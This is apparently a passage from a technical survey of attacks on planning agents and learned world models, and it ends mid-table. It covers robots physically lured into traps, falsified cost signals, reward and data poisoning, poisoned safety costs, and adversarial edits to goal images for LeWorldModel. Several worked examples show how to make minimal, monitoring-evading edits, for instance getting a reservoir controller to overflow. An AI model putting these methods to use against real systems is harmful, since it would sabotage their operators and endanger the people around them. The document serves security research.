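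Shaping creates less ambiguity about the cost function when the planner looks only a few steps ahead. Such a planner's plans end in different states, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) varies from plan to plan, and shaping can change which plan has the lowest cost. The ambiguity comes back if the planner adds an estimate of later costs, as the TD-MPC planners do, and the observer doesn't know that estimate, because a different estimate could cancel the leftover term.

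### What a second setting adds

How much does one policy leave open? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact answer for agents that trade off low cost against keeping their actions random. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) the probability that this leads to s′, and λ the strength of the agent's preference for randomness. Written for costs, their result is

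c(s, a) = J(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) J(s′) − λ ln π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and J(s) is the total cost the agent expects from state s onwards, with the value it places on randomness included. The observer can choose any J at all, and exactly one cost function will then explain the policy. Behaviour shows only the immediate cost and the expected future cost added together, so the observer can't tell how much belongs to each.

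On a 10 × 10 grid with four moves per cell, there are 400 unknown costs. The four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so the policy supplies three independent numbers per cell, or 300 in total. That leaves 100 free numbers, one per cell.

A second policy can remove this freedom if it comes from an agent with the same costs but a different discount factor or different dynamics. The same cost must satisfy the formula in both settings, which gives 400 equations on the grid with only 200 values of J unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that if the settings differ enough, the observer can recover the cost up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this as a result about watching two experts.

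The detour through the square shows why a different discount factor helps. If a second robot counts costs after the square at half their value, the detour costs 5 + 2 = 7 under the original costs and 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 under the shaped ones. If another route had a discounted cost of 8, the robot would take the detour under the original costs but the other route under the shaped ones.

An attacker can rarely change a robot's discount factor, but can often change its surroundings, for instance by making a floor slippery. Cao and colleagues point out that if the two settings are too similar, the equations may be badly conditioned, meaning small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the cost.

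A deadline can also supply the missing information. An agent with ten steps left acts differently from one with two steps left, so the observer effectively sees several policies for the same cost. On a grid with predictable moves, where the agent starts in a corner and can wait there, 19 steps are enough to determine the cost up to a constant, provided the observer knows the policy at each step and any cost charged at the end. Model-predictive control restarts its horizon at every step, so the agent never gets closer to its deadline and the observer loses this extra evidence.

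Uncertain outcomes create another ambiguity. Suppose a robot slips half the time on an icy path. A cost of 2 for a clean crossing and 6 for a slip gives an average of 4, but so does a cost of 4 for either outcome. The robot's decisions depend only on the average. If sand on the ice keeps the robot from ever slipping, the crossing costs 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, and the robot's choice may differ between the two cases.

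Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever the dynamics change, a cost that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average cost in the new setting. The proof lets the cost depend on the outcome of each move, so the theorem doesn't apply to costs that depend only on the current state and action. An observer who knows the form of the cost, as with LeWorldModel's distance formula, also has far fewer possibilities to consider.

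### When the agent's own model is wrong

These results assume that the agent and the observer use the same model of what actions do. A planner with a learned world model chooses actions based on that model's predictions, so an observer who uses the true dynamics will mistake the model's errors for the planner's preferences.

Suppose the delivery robot still minimises time + 2 × risk, but its world model predicts a risk of 1 on the direct route when the true risk is 3.

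| Route | Time | True risk | Predicted risk | Cost the robot calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Detour | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Long way | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The robot now takes the direct route. An observer who knows the true risks infers that 4 + 3w ≤ 7 + w, and so concludes that the weight on risk, w, is at most 1.5, when it is actually 2.

If the robot picks routes with probability proportional to exp(−cost), the mistake is worse. It takes the direct route about 95% of the time, the detour 5% and the long way 0.6%. With a weight of a on time and b on risk, the unrounded frequencies give

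3a − 2b = 3

4a − b = 2

The solution is a = 0.2 and b = −1.2. The observer wrongly concludes that the robot seeks risk, as if an attacker had reversed the risk term in its cost function. The robot actually dislikes risk but has a bad model.

The formula from Cao and colleagues shows the size of this mistake in general. If the agent plans with a learned model T̂, and the observer uses the true T with the agent's own J, the estimated cost is too high by

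γ Σ [T̂(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a)] J(s′)

The observer adds the agent's excess pessimism about an action to the cost of that action, and subtracts its excess optimism.

Real planners make errors of this kind. The movement that minimized V-JEPA 2's cost, for example, was only about half as long as the correct one. If an observer fitted a one-step cost with distance and energy terms to that movement, they would conclude that the two terms have equal weight, even though V-JEPA 2's cost has no energy term.

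An attacker with a copy of the victim's world model can avoid the problem by using the copy instead of the true dynamics. This is easy for agents such as LeWorldModel, whose weights are public. Observers without a copy could try to estimate the model and the cost function together, but a robot whose model predicts little risk can behave identically to one whose cost function doesn't penalize risk.

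### Which attacks survive the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless when every cost that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. An attacker who wants to know where the delivery robot will go tomorrow, with the same roads and parcels, can use a weight of 2 or 3. Even the absurd estimate of −1.2 correctly predicts the routes of the robot with the faulty model. The attacker does need a cost that explains why the robot rejected the alternatives, because a cost of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour and therefore predicts none.

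Predictions for a new setting are less reliable. Suppose the city closes the direct route and opens a fourth one, and the robot's model correctly predicts that the new route has a time of 6 and a risk of 2. The robot calculates a cost of 10 for the new route and 9 for the detour, so it takes the detour. The observer with weights of 0.2 and −1.2 expects it to take the new route. Cao and colleagues compare this to the Lucas critique in economics, which says that people's habits under one policy don't reliably predict what they will do under another, because their decisions depend on the policy.

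Tampering also creates a new setting, but an attacker who doesn't know the exact cost can compensate with a bigger change. If the robot's model is accurate again, hiding one unit of risk on the direct route lowers that route's cost to 4 + 2w, compared with 7 + w for the detour. The attack then works only if w is below 3, and the observed behaviour allows anything from 1.5 to 4. If the attacker hides two units instead, the direct route appears exactly as risky as the detour and three minutes faster, so the robot takes it for any weight in that range. However, a bigger change is easier to notice.

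An attacker can also learn how the victim reacts without recovering its cost function. Experimenters have tried this in two ways, with one robot acting as an obstacle to another.

### Luring a robot into a trap

Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance*, designed an attacker that steers another robot to a chosen spot by getting in its way. The attacker starts without knowing the victim's goal, its equations of motion or its obstacle-avoidance software. The attack has four stages:

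1. The attacker approaches from the front and sides and notes where the victim first swerves. This gives the distance and range of angles at which the victim detects obstacles.
2. After each swerve, the victim heads straight for its goal again. The attacker uses these straight paths to locate the goal, much as Qu and colleagues do.
3. The attacker takes up various positions near the victim and records how it responds. Support vector regression, a standard method for fitting curves to data, turns the records into a model that predicts the victim's next move.
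4. The attacker considers many positions it could move to, predicts the victim's response to each, and picks the one that brings the victim closest to the trap.

An earlier version of the work, *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (2019), suggests a pothole, a cage or an area without a radio signal as possible traps. In one of its simulations, the victim's software samples speeds and turning rates and scores each by heading, distance from obstacles and speed. That score is a cost function with three weights, which the attacker never estimates.

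In simulation, an attacker that stayed active throughout drove this victim to a nearby trap in 89 steps and to a distant one in 296. Li and colleagues also designed a "hands-off" strategy, in which the attacker stands still whenever the victim is already getting closer to the trap. This strategy took 169 steps for the nearby trap and 509 for the distant one, but the attacker moved in only 20 and 78 of them. The victim's path to the nearby trap was also longer, at 6.56 metres instead of 5.52. A cruder attacker that kept pushing the victim in one direction couldn't sustain the attack.

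Li and colleagues then tested both strategies on real wheeled robots in a 5 by 3 metre space. The attacker recorded 200 reactions and estimated the victim's detection radius as 678 pixels, when the true value was 600. It located the goal to within 73 pixels, or about 8 centimetres. The learned model correctly predicted the direction of the victim's movements 91% of the time.

This was accurate enough for both strategies to work with two other obstacles in the room. Under the first strategy, the victim travelled 1,366 pixels from the start of the attack to the trap, compared with a straight-line distance of 1,130. Under the hands-off strategy, the attacker was active for 507 of 1,164 steps.

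The hardware test shows that the attack can work on a physical robot, but Li and colleagues describe one run of each strategy and report no success rate. The attacker also had large advantages. It could move twice as fast as the victim, ceiling cameras tracked both robots, and the victim counted as trapped once it came within about 22 centimetres of the chosen spot. In *white box and black box adversarial attacks to obstacle avoidance* (2023), the attacking robot instead interferes with the victim's sensor readings.

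### Putting an obstacle where the planner struggles

Vemprala and Kapoor also use a moving obstacle, but their attacker tries to make the victim's planning problem harder. The victim minimises a cost of the form

w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a)

Here x is the planned trajectory and a is the positions of the obstacles. The first term penalises undesirable trajectories, such as jerky ones, and the second penalises closeness to obstacles. The attacker is one of the obstacles, so it changes the second term every time it moves, without touching the victim's software.

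The planners in this experiment start with a rough trajectory and improve it step by step, using the slope of the cost to choose the direction of each step. This is slow when the cost surface is shaped like a long, narrow valley, because the steps tend to go from side to side instead of along the valley floor. The condition number, which is the surface's greatest curvature divided by its smallest, measures how severe this problem is. The attacker looks for positions that make it large.

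Since the attacker can't see the cost surface, it watches how sharply the victim turns. Vemprala and Kapoor assumed that an obstacle position that causes a sharp turn also makes the planning problem harder. They fitted a statistical model to the turns caused by randomly placed obstacles, then used Bayesian optimisation, a search method for cases where only a few trials are practical, to find the most disruptive positions.

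That was too slow for real-time use, so Bayesian optimisation appeared only in initial tests. In the reported experiments, the attacker followed a simple rule based on changes in the victim's heading. If the victim turned away from one obstacle, the attacker moved to the other side, so that the victim had trouble in both directions.

The experiments ran entirely in simulation, with two planners for quadrotor drones, called Loco and Fast. Vemprala and Kapoor tested Fast with two optimisation methods, L-BFGS and SLSQP. They also tested a "conservative" setting that gave more weight to avoiding collisions. The table gives the share of 100 trials on a crowded map in which the victim reached its goal without colliding.

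| Planner | Setting | Without the attacker | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loco | Default | 98% | 10% |
| Loco | Conservative | 99% | 53% |
| Fast (L-BFGS) | Default | 84% | 11% |
| Fast (L-BFGS) | Conservative | 100% | 52% |
| Fast (SLSQP) | Default | 88% | 16% |
| Fast (SLSQP) | Conservative | 100% | 44% |

Most failures were collisions with parts of the map rather than with the attacker. An obstacle that moved in a random straight line did much less damage, with the victim reaching its goal in 90% of those trials, so the attacker's choice of position clearly matters. On a map with more open space, the victim rarely crashed but needed more optimisation steps to find each path. A real drone might run out of time to plan.

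The attacker knew the full map and the victim's exact position, but not the weights in the victim's cost function, and it couldn't fly faster than the victim. About half of the attacks succeeded even after the weight on collisions increased.

Vemprala and Kapoor tested the attack only on planners that follow the slope of the cost surface, so it might not carry over to planners like LeWorldModel. LeWorldModel plans with CEM, which doesn't follow the slope, so a narrow valley wouldn't slow it down in the same way. A well-placed obstacle could still raise the cost of every good plan, but only if the planner's cost depends on obstacles, and LeWorldModel's cost depends only on the predicted final scene.

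## Falsifying the cost signal or the data it is learned from

An attacker who can edit the numbers that a robot uses as costs doesn't have to be near the robot, as they would to block its path. They can often calculate how large the edits need to be.

### The smallest change that works

Suppose the attacker wants the delivery robot to take the direct route. Let c stand for the true costs of the routes and c̃ for the false ones. The attacker's problem is then

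minimise ‖c̃ − c‖

subject to c̃(direct) + ε ≤ c̃(r) for every other route r

The double bars measure the size of the change, and ε is the margin by which the direct route has to win. Without a margin, two routes could tie and the robot might take either. With a margin of 0.5, the attacker has several options:

| Attack | Direct | Detour | Long way | Total change | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
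| None | 10 | 9 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the direct route's cost | 8.5 | 9 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Change two costs | 9.25 | 9.75 | 11 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Lower the weight on risk to 1.25 | 7.75 | 8.25 | 11 | 3 | 2.25 |

Which attack is smallest depends on how the attacker measures size. If the attacker wants to edit as few numbers as possible, cutting one cost by 1.5 is best. If a large edit would look suspicious, splitting the change between two routes is better. Lowering the weight from 2 to 1.25 changes the costs the most, but it requires editing only one number and affects every route the robot considers from then on.

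Changing only the weight also limits which routes the attacker can make the planner choose. Suppose a fourth route has a time of 8 and a risk of 2. The detour is faster and safer, so no positive weight on risk could give the fourth route the lowest cost. An attacker who can edit each route's cost separately could do so.

### False costs during learning

A robot that makes many decisions in a row is harder to analyse, because a false cost in one place also affects the decisions that lead there. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) works out the effect for Q-learning, a method that learns the long-run cost of each action by trial and error. In one example, a drone's cost depends on its distance from a destination, so someone who fakes its GPS signal also fakes its costs.

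For each state i and action a, a Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(i, a) of the total cost of taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After an action that leads to state j, the agent updates the estimate:

Q(i, a) ← Q(i, a) + step size × [c̃(i, a) + β min Q(j, b) − Q(i, a)]

The minimum is over the actions b available in the next state, and β is the discount factor. The attacker controls only c̃, the cost the agent receives. Huang and Zhu prove that the estimates still converge if the false costs are bounded and the attacker always reports the same cost for the same state and action. The estimates converge to the values a planner with a perfect model would calculate from the false costs, so the analysis applies to such planners too.

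The false costs can move the learned values by only a limited amount:

‖Q̃ − Q‖ ≤ ‖c̃ − c‖ / (1 − β)

Here Q holds the values learned from the true costs, Q̃ the values learned from the false ones, and the bars stand for the largest difference. The bound is δ/(1 − β) because an error of δ at every step adds up to δ + βδ + β²δ + …. With a discount factor of 0.8, the values can move by up to five times the largest false change, and with 0.99, by up to 100 times.

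Huang and Zhu illustrate this with a simulated reservoir. The agent opens or shuts a valve that feeds a turbine, and the water can be at one of three levels. Negative costs represent income from electricity. With a discount factor of 0.8, the costs and learned values are:

| Water level | Cost of shutting | Cost of opening | Learned value of shutting | Learned value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
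| High | 30 | −5 | 8.71 | −26.61 |
| Medium | 6 | −10 | −15.48 | −27.19 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | −19.12 | −15.30 |

The agent opens the valve at the high and medium levels and shuts it at the low level. Suppose an attacker wants it to keep the valve shut at the high level, so that the reservoir overflows. The two values for that level are 35.32 apart, so at least one of them has to move by 17.66 or more. Changes to the costs smaller than 17.66/5, or about 3.53, therefore can't succeed. Huang and Zhu use the term "robust region" for the range of false costs that differ too little from the true costs to work.

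This guarantee is correct but very conservative. Adding the same amount to every cost doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the attacker only needs to lower the cost of shutting the valve at the high level by more than 35.32 relative to the other costs. The attacker can cut that one cost by slightly more than 35.32, or cut it by slightly more than 17.66 and raise all the others by the same amount. The smallest attack that works is five times as large as the minimum implied by the guarantee.

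Whether falsified costs change an agent's policy depends on the direction of the falsification as well as its size. In a variant of the example, Huang and Zhu changed the six costs by 0.2 to 2. The learned values rose by 3.7 to 5.7, but the agent's policy stayed the same because the values rose by similar amounts.

### Teaching a chosen policy

To find false costs that do work, the attacker can start from the target policy. Let J̃(i) be the total false cost of following it from state i. The agent learns the target policy exactly when every other action a satisfies

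c̃(i, a) + β Σ p(i, j, a) J̃(j) > J̃(i)

where p(i, j, a) is the probability of moving from i to j. Any single departure from the target policy has to look more expensive than following it. Ng and Russell's method for inferring rewards rests on essentially the same inequality. They start with a policy and look for rewards that explain it, while the attacker picks a policy and makes up costs that will produce it.

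For example, suppose the attacker wants the valve shut at the high level and open at the other two. The attacker first assigns those three actions any costs, such as 3, 2 and 1. The totals from the three levels are then 15, 7.14 and 5. Opening the valve at the high level leads to later costs worth 7.6, so its immediate cost must be more than 7.4 for the total to exceed 15. The attacker sets the other two costs in the same way. An attacker who can falsify every cost can therefore teach the agent any policy.

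Sometimes it is enough to falsify the costs in only some states. Suppose the attacker has the same target but can't change the costs at the low level. The condition for that level is approximately

c(low, shut) > −0.59 c̃(high, shut) − 0.48 c̃(medium, open) + 2.07 c(low, open)

Because both false costs have negative coefficients, the attacker can make the right side as small as necessary by raising those costs, whatever the true costs at the low level. Shutting the valve lets the water rise, so it becomes a bad choice once the false costs of the higher levels are high enough.

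In general, the attacker writes one such condition for each action the agent must reject in a state whose costs the attacker can't falsify. Let H be the matrix of coefficients on the false costs in these conditions. If some vector x makes every entry of Hx negative, the attack works whatever the true costs are elsewhere, because the attacker can scale x up until all the conditions hold.

Huang and Zhu note that in the reservoir example, the attack can succeed by falsifying only the costs at the high level. The attacker could leave the costs at the other levels unchanged and report a cost of 10 for shutting the valve at the high level and 43 for opening it. The agent would then shut the valve when the water is high and open it when the water is low, the opposite of what it should do. An engineer who checked the costs at the low level would find nothing wrong.

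Huang and Zhu call these attacks "stealthy" only in the sense that the false costs are consistent, so a cost of 43 for an action that normally earns 5 would still be easy to spot. The attacker also needs to know how the water level responds to the valve. A later chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020), extends the analysis to temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-run cost of a fixed policy. The error added by the attack is again at most a constant times the size of the attack. This bound matters for planners that learn to estimate costs beyond their planning horizon, such as the TD-MPC family, although the proof covers simpler estimators than theirs.

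### Poisoning recorded data

Many world models learn from recordings, which an attacker may be able to edit before training starts. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied agents that estimate both the dynamics and the rewards from a fixed set of recordings and then plan with the estimates. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the attacker changes only the rewards.

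The simplest victim keeps a table that estimates the reward for each state and action as the average of the recorded rewards. Ma and colleagues look for the smallest edits to the recorded rewards that make the target action better than every alternative in every state by a margin of ε. This is a convex problem with linear constraints, so standard software can find the best solution, and a solution exists for every target policy.

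They also give limits on how large the edits must be. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus ε. Then the largest edit in the best attack lies between

½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ

where γ is the discount factor. The delivery robot makes a single choice, so γ is effectively zero and the two limits are equal. The direct route falls short by 1 and the margin is 0.5, so Δ is 1.5 and the largest edit is 0.75, as in the table of attacks on the three routes.

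The total amount of editing grows with the amount of data. If the robot has recorded 100 trips on the direct route, the attacker has to remove 150 points in total to lower the average by 1.5. The attacker could take 1.5 points off every trip or 5 points off 30 of them. More data means more work for the attacker, but it doesn't reduce the share of the data the attacker has to change.

In the first experiment, an agent could stay where it was or move to a second location. The recorded rewards were 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and the attacker wanted the agent to keep moving. With a margin of 1, the best attack swapped the two rewards, which is a complete cost reversal apart from an added constant. The large margin caused this reversal. With a margin of 0.1, rewards of 0.45 for staying and 0.55 for moving would have been enough.

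The second experiment used a grid in which most cells gave a reward of −1, some gave −10, and the goal gave 2. The agent normally avoided the −10 cells, but the attacker wanted it to take a shortcut through two of them. The smallest attack had a size of 2.64, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared edits. The original rewards had a size of 21.61 by the same measure.

When Ma and colleagues minimised the sum of the absolute edits instead, the attack changed only one reward in the dataset. It added 3.27 to the reward for trying to move up from the goal cell, where the agent stays once it arrives. The agent could then collect this reward repeatedly, so arriving sooner was worth the two penalties of −10. The attack left the rewards for the dangerous cells unchanged, so checking those wouldn't have revealed it.

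In a third experiment, the agent could go to either of two goals, and the attacker wanted it to go to the more distant one. The attacker achieved this by changing 12 of the 124 rewards by a total of 1.05, while the absolute values of the original rewards added up to 121.

### Poisoning a fitted cost function

Ma and colleagues' other victim fits a formula instead of filling in a table. It controls a simulated vehicle with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, like the linear-quadratic regulators that Qu and colleagues' attacker learned to predict. The vehicle's state consists of its position and velocity in two dimensions, and the true cost is

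L(s, a) = ½ sᵀs + 0.1 aᵀa

where s is the state and a is the force on the vehicle. This cost is lowest when the vehicle is at rest at the origin. The learner doesn't know the formula. It fits a quadratic cost and a linear model of the dynamics to 400 recorded steps of random driving.

The attacker wanted the vehicle to stop near (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), and succeeded with very small edits to the rewards. The edits had a size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, or roughly 0.04 per reward compared with a typical reward of about 5.6. The poisoned learner's policy matched the target to the precision that Ma and colleagues report. When the attacker instead aimed to edit as few rewards as possible, it changed only 10 of the 400.

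The edits can be so small partly because different cost functions can produce the same behaviour. This makes the true cost function harder to infer, but it helps the attacker, who can choose whichever cost function produces the target policy with the least editing.

The delivery robot shows how errors spread through a fitted formula. Suppose the robot learns its weight on risk by least squares from one labelled trip on each route, with the weight on time fixed at 1. The correct labels of 10, 9 and 11 give a weight of 2. If the attacker lowers the direct route's label from 10 to 7.5, the fitted weight drops to 1.25. This one false label reduces the weight the robot gives to risk on every road in the city, including roads that aren't in the data.

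A fitted formula also restricts the attacker, because the target policy must be optimal for some cost the learner can represent. For example, no positive weight on risk can make the delivery robot take a route that is both slower and riskier. To meet this requirement, Ma and colleagues' attacker uses the best policy for a quadratic cost centred on the new destination as its target. The researchers also had to simplify the problem to make it convex, so smaller attacks than the ones they found might exist.

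Their attacker knows the full dataset and the learning algorithm, which is realistic for an insider or a data supplier but much less so for an outsider. Both attacked systems are also far simpler than a neural network trained on video, such as Crosby and colleagues' planner, which learns its cost from success and failure labels. Flipping some of those labels could presumably distort the cost, but the convexity results don't apply to neural networks, so the attacker would have no guarantee of finding the smallest set of flips.

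### Changing rewards or changing the dynamics

An attacker might instead change what the agent's actions do. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares this with changing the rewards. The attacker in the paper knows the true rewards and dynamics but not which learning algorithm the agent uses.

Rakhsha and colleagues first simplify the problem by proving that the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with policies that differ from it in a single state. If the target policy outperforms each of these by the margin, it outperforms all the others too. With 100 states and two actions in each, this reduces the number of policies to check from 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 to 100.

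Changing the rewards is then a convex problem that always has a solution. Changing the dynamics is harder and sometimes impossible. For example, if every state gives the same reward, no change to the dynamics can make one policy better than another.

In the main simulation, an agent moved left or right among four states, and the attacker wanted it always to move right. The reward attack worked at every margin Rakhsha and colleagues tried, up to 1, but the dynamics attack became impossible above 0.85. Finding a reward attack took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for a dynamics attack. With 100 states, the times rose to 0.8 and 157 seconds.

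*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) lets the attacker change the rewards and the transition dynamics together, and finds that this can require a smaller total change than altering either alone. An attacker who poisons a learned world model changes the agent's beliefs about the dynamics rather than the dynamics themselves.

The best attack also depends on whether the agent learns after the attacker has finished or while the attack is still going on. If the agent plans once from fixed data, it is often cheapest to change the rewards for target and non-target actions alike. But if the agent learns as it goes, the attacker has to keep falsifying the reward for a target action every time the agent takes it. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the target actions alone and lower the rewards only for the alternatives:

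R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − χ(s, a)

Here R is the true reward and R̂ is the false one. The penalty χ is just large enough for the target policy to outperform the others by the margin. It is zero for the target action.

If the delivery robot learned its costs from experience, the attacker could report a cost of 10.5 whenever the robot took the detour and leave the direct route at 10. The robot would gradually settle on the direct route, after which nearly all the costs it received would be true. An engineer who began monitoring the signal then might see nothing unusual.

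Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this happens for any learner whose regret, the reward lost so far by not acting optimally, grows more slowly than time. They confirmed it in 20 simulated runs with a standard learning algorithm, in which the agent learned the target policy and the average falsification per step fell towards zero. When the attacker instead used the attack designed for fixed data, total falsification grew in proportion to time, so the average did not fall towards zero.

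### Poisoned safety costs

In the experiments above, a single number covers both success at the task and safety. Safe reinforcement learning usually separates the two. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total safety cost below a limit d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

A delivery robot designed this way might minimise its travel time while keeping risk at or below 1. It would take the detour because the direct route has a risk of 3. An attacker could make the robot take the direct route by lowering that route's estimated risk to 1 or by raising the limit to 3. Hiding one unit of risk, which was enough against the original robot, would no longer work.

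Engineers often set the limit by hand, as in *PNAct* (2025), which develops backdoor attacks on agents of this kind. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) considers cases where nobody can write down the safety requirement, so the system has to learn both the cost function and the limit. An attacker who corrupts such a system's training data might be able to shift either one.

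Either change would make the delivery robot look better on ordinary performance measures. It would still deliver every parcel, and the trip would take 4 minutes instead of 7. The true risk would triple, but only someone who measured it would notice. Liu and colleagues warn about this danger in their survey.

Liu and colleagues' warning is plausible, but they infer it from how safe reinforcement learning separates reward from cost. They cite background work on safe learning and control but no experiment with a poisoned safety cost, and their table of representative attacks doesn't include one. They note that existing safety benchmarks record the costs an agent incurs, but not how often a safety checker approves an action that turns out to be unsafe.

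The closest measured result comes from Ma and colleagues' grid world, where the attacked agent still reached its goal but passed through two heavily penalised cells on the way. The agent planned with a model estimated from data, so the basic pattern is real, but the model was a small table and the agent had no separate safety cost.

Wang and colleagues' survey lists two attacks that may come closer to a direct test. They classify BadDreamer as an attack on a world model's data and observations, and TrojanWorld as an attack on its feedback and updates. These classifications don't show whether either attack corrupts a safety cost while leaving task performance intact.

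A direct test would be fairly simple to design. SafeDreamer, a 2023 agent that predicts safety costs in imagined futures, would be a suitable target. An experimenter could train one copy on correct safety labels and another on poisoned ones, then compare their task scores, predicted costs and actual violations. If Liu and colleagues are right, the two copies would have similar task scores and predicted costs, but the poisoned one would commit more violations.

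## Changing the goal through what the planner sees

LeWorldModel's cost is a distance to the embedding of a goal picture, so anyone who can edit the picture can change the cost of every plan without modifying the code or the weights. The model doesn't learn this cost from labels, so an attacker has no labels to falsify.

### How a false goal reorders the plans

Suppose the attacker shifts the goal embedding from z_g to z_g + d. A plan with the predicted outcome ẑ then costs

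‖ẑ − (z_g + d)‖² = ‖ẑ − z_g‖² − 2d·(ẑ − z_g) + ‖d‖²

The first term on the right is the original cost. The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the planner's choice. The middle term lowers the cost of plans that miss the true goal in the direction of d and raises the cost of plans that miss it in the opposite direction.

Suppose an embedding is a single number and the true goal is 0. Plan A ends at 0 and has a cost of 0, while plan B ends at 4 and has a cost of 16. If the attacker moves the goal to 3, plan A's cost becomes 9 and plan B's becomes 1. The planner switches to B as soon as the false goal passes 2, the midpoint between the two outcomes, so the attacker doesn't have to match B's outcome exactly.

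Editing the camera image leaves the goal unchanged, but the world model starts its predictions from the wrong scene, so every ẑ is wrong. *ReRoGCRL* (2023) also distinguishes false goals from false states, but for agents that use a learned policy instead of a planner.

### Making the false picture

Bhosikar and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on LeWorldModel. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the attack on the goal picture has four steps:

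1. The attacker renders a counterfactual scene, which is identical to the goal picture except that the block is about 17 pixels away. This is twice the error that the task allows.
2. The encoder turns the counterfactual scene into a target embedding, z*.
3. The attacker searches for a slightly altered version of the real goal picture whose embedding is as close as possible to z*. No pixel value may change by more than a fixed limit.
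4. The planner receives the altered picture as its goal.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most 4. The search uses projected gradient descent. Each step computes how every pixel affects the distance to z*, changes all the pixels in the direction that reduces the distance, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The full search takes about half a second per image on one graphics processor and uses only the encoder, not the world model's predictions or the planner.

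To check the result, Bhosikar and colleagues trained a separate network to read object positions from the embeddings of clean images. This network placed the block closer to its false position than to its true one in 73% of scenes with a limit of 4/255, and in 98% with a limit of 8/255. The pusher's decoded position typically moved by only about 6 pixels, so the attack mainly affects the block, as intended.

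Random noise of up to 8/255 moved the embedding by at most 0.42, but a false block position requires a move of 7 to 18. The attack succeeds because its thousands of tiny changes all push the embedding in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel out.

### Why the block dominates the distance

The attack is so damaging on Push-T because the block's position has a large influence on the cost. Moving the block by one pixel shifts the embedding by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.28 for moving the pusher by one pixel. When the experimenters copied only the block's position and angle from one scene into another, this reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two scenes. Copying the pusher's position reproduced 44%. (The effects overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100.)

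Hu and colleagues had earlier reported that the physical state of the scene barely influences LeWorldModel's distances, with a rank correlation of 0.13. Bhosikar and colleagues found that this is because the distance levels off as the block moves. Moving the block by 16 pixels produces 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and 32 pixels produces 88%. Beyond that, the distance changes little as the block moves farther. Among the closest 5% of scene pairs, the correlation is 0.41. These short distances matter most when the planner is choosing between plans that all end near the goal, and they are the ones the attacker exploits.

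The encoder's direction for "the block is further right" changes as the block moves, and after 32 pixels it bears little resemblance to the original. An attacker therefore has to run the search again for each scene, rather than compute one change and add it to every picture.

### What happened on Push-T

Bhosikar and colleagues ran 300 episodes per condition, with the same starting positions and the same random numbers in the planner's search. The table gives the share of episodes in which the block ended up where the true goal picture showed it.

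| Change to the image | Goal picture edited | Camera images edited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Attack, 4/255 | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Attack, 8/255 | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Unaltered picture of the false scene | 18.3% | 27.0% |

In the last row, the experimenters gave the planner a clean picture of the counterfactual scene, which serves as a perfect fake. At 8/255, the attack does nearly as much damage, although the picture still looks like the true goal to a person.

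The attack often steered the block toward the false position. With the goal picture edited at 8/255, the block ended closer to the false position than to the true one in 65% of episodes, compared with 6% at 1/255, where the attack had little effect. When the attacker moved the false block 35 pixels away instead of 17, success at 8/255 fell to 7.7%.

At 4/255, the results for the more distant target also show that spoiling a task is easier than controlling it. The separate network placed the block nearer the false position in only 24% of scenes, but planning success still dropped to 25.0%. This is probably because the task tolerates an error of only about 9 pixels, so moving the goal partway towards the false position is enough to make the planner miss.

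Shifting the block in the camera images moves its final position in the opposite direction. If the block appears 17 pixels to the right of its real position, the planner will stop pushing when the apparent block reaches the goal, which leaves the real block 17 pixels to the left of the goal.

The attacker also has more work to do, because each image the robot plans from needs a new edit. This is easy on Push-T, where an episode lasts 50 time steps and the planner replans after 25, but a robot that replanned several times a second would leave the attacker much less time. A shortened search for the edit takes 0.1 seconds per image and fools the encoder in 70% of scenes, compared with 73% for the full search.

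### Other tasks, and why Cube is different

The attack on the goal picture also worked on LeWorldModel's three other standard tasks. In Two-Room, an agent moves to a location in a two-room layout. In Reacher, an arm moves to a target pose, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The tests ran for 250 episodes on each task.

| Task | Clean | Random noise, 8/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Perfect fake |
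|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0% | 87.7% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Two-Room | 86.0% | 87.2% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% |
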